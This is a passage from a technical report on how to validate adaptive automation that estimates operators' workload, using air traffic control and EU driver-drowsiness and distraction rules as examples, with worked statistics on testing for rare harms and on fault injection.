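| 4. Closed-loop trials | Does acting on the estimate help? | Results that don't come from the sensors | Randomly timed help, or a simple rule, does as well |
| 5. Injected faults | What happens when the estimate is wrong or missing? | Performance at set error rates, and recovery | Operators tolerate fewer errors than silent running found |
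| 6. Limited release | Does harm appear over months of use? | Harmful events per hour, operators' reversals | Any harm on a list agreed in advance, or a failed return to fixed behaviour |

Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks*, propose testing in four increasingly realistic phases. Volunteers first wear the sensors while playing a computer game. Testing then moves to a program or trainer that reproduces the core of the job, to a full simulator, and finally to the job itself. Games are cheap and attract volunteers but may be a poor match for the work. Full simulators are expensive, and tests on the job can disrupt it or require certification. As testing proceeds, the developers drop sensors that prove irrelevant or redundant, so professionals get a lighter and more finished system.

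That is a sensible way to save money, but a sensor that adds nothing in a game may matter in a control tower, since models often fail when the task changes. Developers can safely drop a sensor early if it is uncomfortable, but they should test it on the real task before dropping it as uninformative. The proposal also gives no pass mark or reason to stop for any phase. It mainly covers where to test, so developers could combine it with the six stages, for example by checking the labels in a game and again in a simulator.

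### Labels, new people and silent running

When overload is rare, even a small rate of labelling error can make a good estimator look poor. Suppose 500 of 10,000 windows are overloaded, and the labelling method is right for 95 per cent of overloaded windows and 95 per cent of normal ones. It correctly labels 475 overloaded windows, but it also labels 475 normal ones as overload. Even a perfect estimator would then appear to miss half of the overload, because half of the windows labelled as overload are actually normal.

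Requiring two labels to agree, such as the operator's rating and an observer's judgement, helps if their errors are independent. In this example, about 451 real and 24 false cases of overload would remain. The windows where the labels disagree are probably the hardest to classify, so developers should report how many they left out.

For the second stage, developers should freeze the model and its thresholds, then test them on people, days and tasks not used in development, which also prevents data leakage. This test needs more people than most studies have had. If the estimate fails for one operator in 20, a test with 12 people has a 54 per cent chance of missing every such operator. With 59 people, the chance falls to 5 per cent. To measure a sensitivity of about 80 per cent to within 10 points either way, developers need about 60 separate episodes of overload, and 60 windows of data from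 one afternoon do not count as 60 episodes. If a short individual test reveals that the estimate fails for an operator, that person could still use fixed rules.

In silent running, the system estimates operators' workload during real work and logs what it would have done, but changes nothing. This shows how often overload occurs on the job, which laboratory tests can't show. Neither operators nor supervisors should see the estimates, because seeing a reading can change how people feel, and fear of being watched can change how they behave.

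Reviewing only the alarms would reveal false alarms but not missed overloads. In the example shift, 10 of the 740 windows without an alarm contain overload, so a reviewer who checked 100 of them at random would find one or two on average. The reviewer should find more by starting with windows that have heavy traffic, slow responses or a poor signal, but developers still need a random sample to estimate the total number of misses.

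Silent running can badly underestimate how often the system would switch. Under the constant demand that produced about 150 mode changes an hour in the earlier example, a silent log would show only one. The workload estimate would rise past the start threshold and stay there, because the system would not be providing the help that brings it down.

### How much testing rare harms need

Silent running also can't show how often adaptation causes harm, because nothing adapts. Trials in which the system acts can, but a short trial without harm is only weak evidence that harm is rare. If harmful events happen independently at a steady rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5 per cent when rn = ln 20, or about 3, so after n hours without a harmful event, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is about 3/n per hour.

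| Test with no harmful event | Hours | Excludes rates above about |
|---|---|---|
| 12 people for 15 minutes each, as in Toulouse | 3 | One an hour |
| 14 people for 45 minutes each, as in the Italian vigilance study | 10.5 | One in 3.5 hours |
| 375 eight-hour shifts | 3,000 | One in 1,000 hours |
| 3,750 eight-hour shifts | 30,000 | One in 10,000 hours |

Twenty controllers working five shifts a week would take almost four weeks to reach 3,000 hours, which is feasible in a limited release but not in most laboratories. If one harmful event occurs, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, so excluding a rate of one in 1,000 hours would take about 4,700 hours in total.

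The trial hours also have to resemble those in which people will use the system. If operators are overloaded 5 per cent of the time, 3,000 hours contain only 150 hours of overload, and a trial without a harmful event rules out only rates above one in 50 overloaded hours. A summer with much heavier traffic could therefore bring harm that a winter trial did not reveal. The hours should also be spread over many people, because 12 operators working 250 hours each may not represent everyone who will use the system.

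Comparing work with and without the system takes far longer. Suppose aircraft get too close together once in 1,000 hours without the system. Developers would need about 23,000 hours with it and 23,000 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that it doubles this rate.

A test can be shorter if it counts warning signs that occur more often than the harm itself. Grzeszczuk and colleagues point out that a simulated session without a collision isn't necessarily a success, because aircraft may have come closer than the rules allow, or the controller may have issued a clearance that would lead to a collision if radio contact failed. Such errors provide more data per hour than collisions do, but they are useful only to the extent that they predict accidents.

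### Closed-loop trials

The trials should compare the adaptive system against no automated help, help given at random times or at times copied from another operator's session (a yoked control), and help that operators switch on themselves. Developers should also test the simplest rule that might do the same job, such as one based on the number of aircraft. Operators should not have to wear sensors that work no better than that rule.

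A trial needs about 64 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit of half a standard deviation. If everyone works under both conditions and their two scores correlate at 0.5, about 34 people in total are enough. The main outcome must not come from the sensors that trigger the help.

Veyrié and colleagues argue that task performance alone is not enough to judge such a system. They recommend also measuring the operator's workload, awareness, fatigue and stress, and how well the person and the software share the work. Average performance can also improve while safety gets worse. Suppose 20 responses each take 10 seconds without help. If help shortens 19 of them to 8 seconds but lengthens the other to 40, the average falls to 9.6 seconds, even though the 40-second response might cause an accident.

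| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Worst cases | The slowest 5 per cent of responses, and the results of the person who did worst |
| Events that the interface had hidden | Late or missed detection of aircraft that turn towards the sector after the filter has removed them |
| Awareness after handoffs | Questions about the returned task within 30 seconds, checked against the simulation |
| Mode changes | Changes per hour, the shortest gap between two, and how many the operator reversed |
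| Manual recovery | Time to regain safe control after an unannounced failure, compared with people who had worked manually |
| Reliance after a known error | How often operators check the system before and after it makes an obvious mistake |

The rule of three applies to counts of events as well as to hours. If 30 controllers each face four hidden aircraft and notice all 120 in time, the trial rules out miss rates above about 2.5 per cent. But if controllers come to expect these aircraft, they will start looking for them, and the trial will underestimate the miss rate.

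Tests of manual recovery give even less data, because only the first failure surprises each operator. If thirty people all recover in time, the true rate of failed recoveries could still be as high as about 10 per cent. After the system makes an error, more checking by operators isn't always better, because some may go too far and refuse help they need.

### Making the system fail on purpose

Fault injection means feeding the system wrong or missing data to see how it responds. In a simulator, software between the workload estimator and the trigger can report overload when the operator is coping, keep the estimate low during a scripted traffic peak, cut off the signal, or keep repeating the last good value. The last fault may be the most dangerous, because a frozen estimate looks the same as a steady workload.

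Real errors cluster, so experimenters should inject errors in runs as well as singly. They should also time some errors to coincide with a handoff or a conflict between aircraft, because randomly timed ones would rarely do so. They should report these results separately, since including them in the average would exaggerate the typical harm.

Developers can repeat the trial with different shares of false alarms to find the share at which operators do no better than without the system, then compare it with the share found in silent running. If the system stops helping when half of its alarms are false, one like that in the example shift should not proceed to deployment, because 83 per cent of its alarms are false. Developers should repeat the comparison for misses, because operators may tolerate the two kinds of error very differently.

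Testers can cut off the workload signal to check whether the system keeps the current division of tasks and tells the operator that it has no estimate. Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) already includes a simple version of this check for cars. If dark sunglasses or a hat stop a driver-monitoring system from working, the system must inform the driver within ten seconds. If the camera is in the instrument cluster, the tester blocks its view for at least ten seconds with a hand on top of the steering wheel.

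Fault injection saves the most time when a fault is rare. Suppose the sensors fail once in 1,000 hours, and the developers want these failures to cause harm less than once in 100,000 hours. If they waited for natural failures, they would need about 300,000 hours without harm to show this. In a simulator, they need to show that fewer than one failure in 100 causes harm, which takes about 300 injected failures without harm. This assumes that operators respond in the simulator as they would at work, and that the developers know the real failure rate.

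The method saves little testing when errors are common. The example shift has about 23 false alarms an hour, so keeping harm below one event in 1,000 hours requires that fewer than one in 23,000 false alarms cause harm. Showing this takes about 68,000 harmless false alarms, as many as would occur in 3,000 hours of ordinary use.

### Limited release

A first release should cover one adaptation with little potential for harm, at a few workplaces, with operators who have agreed to take part. Each time the system adapts, it should log the signal quality, the workload estimate, the trigger, what it did and whether the operator reversed it. Without a record of signal quality, investigators can't tell whether a wrong estimate came from the model or from a loose electrode.

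Logging can conflict with privacy rules. In the EU, drowsiness and distraction monitors in cars may continuously record and retain only the data they need to function, so a manufacturer that wanted to study months of errors would probably need a separate test fleet with drivers who had consented.

Switching back to fixed behaviour should also be tested. Turning off the help during a traffic peak returns all the work to the operator at once, and an operator who has used the adaptive display for months may be out of practice with the fixed one. Operators should practise both making the switch and using the fixed display. If developers change the model, the thresholds or the display, they can't simply add hours logged on the old version to those on the new one.

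### What car makers have to prove

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets the test for the EU's compulsory drowsiness warning, which covers new passenger and goods vehicles that can exceed 70 km/h. At least ten people drive in a simulator or on a road until they become drowsy, and rate their sleepiness on the Karolinska scale about every five minutes. The system must warn the driver at level 8 ("sleepy, some effort to keep awake") or earlier, at level 7.

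Average sensitivity, the share of drowsy episodes the system detects, must be above 40 per cent, or 35 per cent on an open road. Alternatively, the manufacturer can show that the lower end of a 90 per cent confidence interval is above 20 per cent, or 17.5 per cent on an open road. A test with ten people can't measure sensitivity precisely. If each person has one drowsy episode, a system with a true sensitivity of only 30 per cent has about a 15 per cent chance of passing the 40 per cent test.

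The Commission defines false positives but sets no limit on them beyond a general duty to avoid or minimise errors. Manufacturers can also exclude participants who never became drowsy, although those people would provide the best data on false alarms. A device that beeped every five minutes would breach that duty but still score 100 per cent for sensitivity.

The treatment of doubtful ratings also favours the system. Suppose a driver gives ratings of 6, 8 and 7. A warning around the 8 counts as a correct detection, but a missing warning does not count as a miss if the manufacturer continued the test long enough to get the final 7.

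The Commission recommends muting the warnings during the test so that they don't wake the driver before the next rating. This form of silent running is a good way to measure how well the system detects drowsiness, but it can't show whether a warning makes a drowsy driver stop. Official testers then run a procedure that the manufacturer proposes. The system passes as soon as it gives a warning, and the testers can repeat a failed test twice.

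The distraction rules cover where drivers look. According to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, the requirement extended from new vehicle types to all new vehicles in July 2026. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) require a warning when a driver looks down for about 3.5 seconds at speeds of 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more.

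An official check needs only one test driver, by default without glasses, a hat or a beard. The driver looks at points such as the glove box and their own lap. The system fails only if it misses the same point in the first test and in two retests. Manufacturers must also submit results from repeated tests with a representative range of drivers, but the Commission sets no minimum number of people. It requires manufacturers to minimise false positives but sets no limit on them. In March 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted a proposal based on these rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

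Euro NCAP's voluntary safety ratings go further on false alarms. Its *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests both detection rates and false-alert rates, but calls them "indicative only and NOT a pass criteria". The last column applies the rule of three to the suggested false-alert rates.

| Driver's state | Suggested detection rate | Suggested false alerts per hour | Hours without a false alert needed to support that rate |
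|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsy | 40% | 0.5 | 6 |
| Long distraction | 60–80% | 0.05 | 60 |
| Microsleep | 40% | 0.01 | 300 |
| Asleep | 40% | 0.005 | 600 |
| Unresponsive | 60% | 0.001 | 3,000 |

The guidance suggests 60 to 200 hours of ordinary driving for measuring false alerts. Even 200 hours without a false alert would rule out only rates above 0.015 an hour, which is 15 times the suggested rate of false alerts for an unresponsive driver. The car may stop itself when it classifies the driver as unresponsive, so the false alert with the most serious consequences has the weakest evidence. Three people could also meet the suggested minimum numbers of drivers of each age, height and skin type.

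Euro NCAP's laboratories check a random selection of the manufacturer's claims, with the test driver wearing a randomly chosen cap, hat, face mask or pair of dark glasses. They also test whether braking or lane support changes when the driver looks away. For drowsiness, Euro NCAP relies mainly on the manufacturer's evidence but reserves the right to investigate. During a drive on public roads, the tester notes irrelevant warnings, such as a drowsiness alert when the tester feels wide awake. These checks test whether the system works as described, but they don't compare adaptive help with randomly timed or constant help.

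### Aviation guidance and the ban on reading emotions

European aviation guidance deals more directly with adaptive automation because it covers AI that shares tasks with people. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, uses "Level 2" for AI that decides or acts under human oversight. Its 2024 concept paper labels systems that can reassign tasks in real time "2B", as Veyrié and colleagues explain. Developers should document who does what, preserve human oversight and give users timely, understandable information. Veyrié and colleagues describe CODA as an early exploration rather than a mature 2B system.

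In September 2026, EASA was still working towards detailed AI requirements for particular areas of aviation, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). It had published proposed guidance on AI trustworthiness on 10 November 2025, as the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) announced. The proposal covers human factors, ethics and assurance for both AI assistance and human-AI teaming, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

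The EU's AI Act can rule out a design before anyone tests it. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned AI that infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons (Technology's Legal Edge, *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace*, 2025). Emotion recognition that the ban doesn't cover counts as high-risk and must meet strict requirements.

The ban does not cover fatigue monitoring, because the European Commission's guidelines treat fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* gives the guidelines' example of detecting fatigue in professional pilots to prevent accidents. The ban also applies only to systems that use biometric data, which includes facial expressions, typing patterns and posture, according to the law firm Freshfields. It therefore does not cover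 an estimate of workload based on the number of aircraft in a sector.

Judging by the fatigue example, estimating workload from EEG or heart rate is probably allowed too, because workload isn't an emotion either. That inference is weaker if the system also reports stress, as CODA's does. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) notes that the Commission reads the safety exception narrowly. The exception doesn't cover general wellbeing, so detecting burnout or depression at work remains illegal. A developer who needs only workload would be wise to leave stress out and to stop employers from using the data for anything except safety.

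The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* (2026) also stresses that the Act doesn't ban all emotion recognition. But the Act is still changing, and THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) reports that new rules began to apply on 2 December 2026. Developers should therefore check legal advice from 2025 against the current text.

### Whether to release before the evidence is complete

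Completing all six stages could take years, during which overloaded operators would go without help. The European Commission accepted a similar argument for drowsiness warnings, and set the required sensitivity at a level it considered attainable because the technology was still fairly immature. A warning that catches 40 per cent of drowsy episodes may well be better than none if its false alarms do little harm.

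Delaying deployment can allow preventable errors. Suppose 500 controllers would each use a system for 1,000 hours a year, and it would prevent one serious error in every 10,000 hours. Waiting a year would allow 50 serious errors. But if the system also caused one serious error in every 5,000 hours, a year of use would add 100 errors while preventing 50. A 3,000-hour trial in which the system caused no serious errors couldn't rule that out, because it would exclude only rates above one in 1,000 hours.

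Developers can avoid much of this dilemma by first releasing adaptations that do little harm when wrong and that operators can easily reverse. The table gives one reasonable way to match the evidence to the stakes.

| Adaptation | Evidence needed before general release |
|---|---|
| Highlighting the aircraft that is calling | Silent running and a short trial to check for distraction |
| Suggesting a handoff that the operator can refuse | The same, plus a full closed-loop comparison and injected false alarms |
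| Taking over a routine task unless the operator objects | The same, plus injected misses and sensor loss, awareness after handoffs and manual recovery |
| Hiding aircraft, or returning conflict resolution to the operator | All six stages, with thousands of logged hours |

An adaptation is reversible only if the operator notices it in time, and a missing aircraft is hard to notice. Small harms also add up. A two-second distraction that happens 182 times in a shift takes up six minutes. Operators may come to depend on even a harmless aid, so developers should keep logging after release and repeat the manual-recovery test after several months.

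Evidence that an estimate is accurate enough for a harmless use doesn't justify a riskier use. Euro NCAP suggests a detection rate of only 40 per cent for drowsiness, which may be enough for a warning beep. But if the same estimate also controls lane support, six in ten drowsy drivers could get less support when they need more. A developer who connects an existing estimate to a new function should repeat the closed-loop trials and the fault injection for that function.
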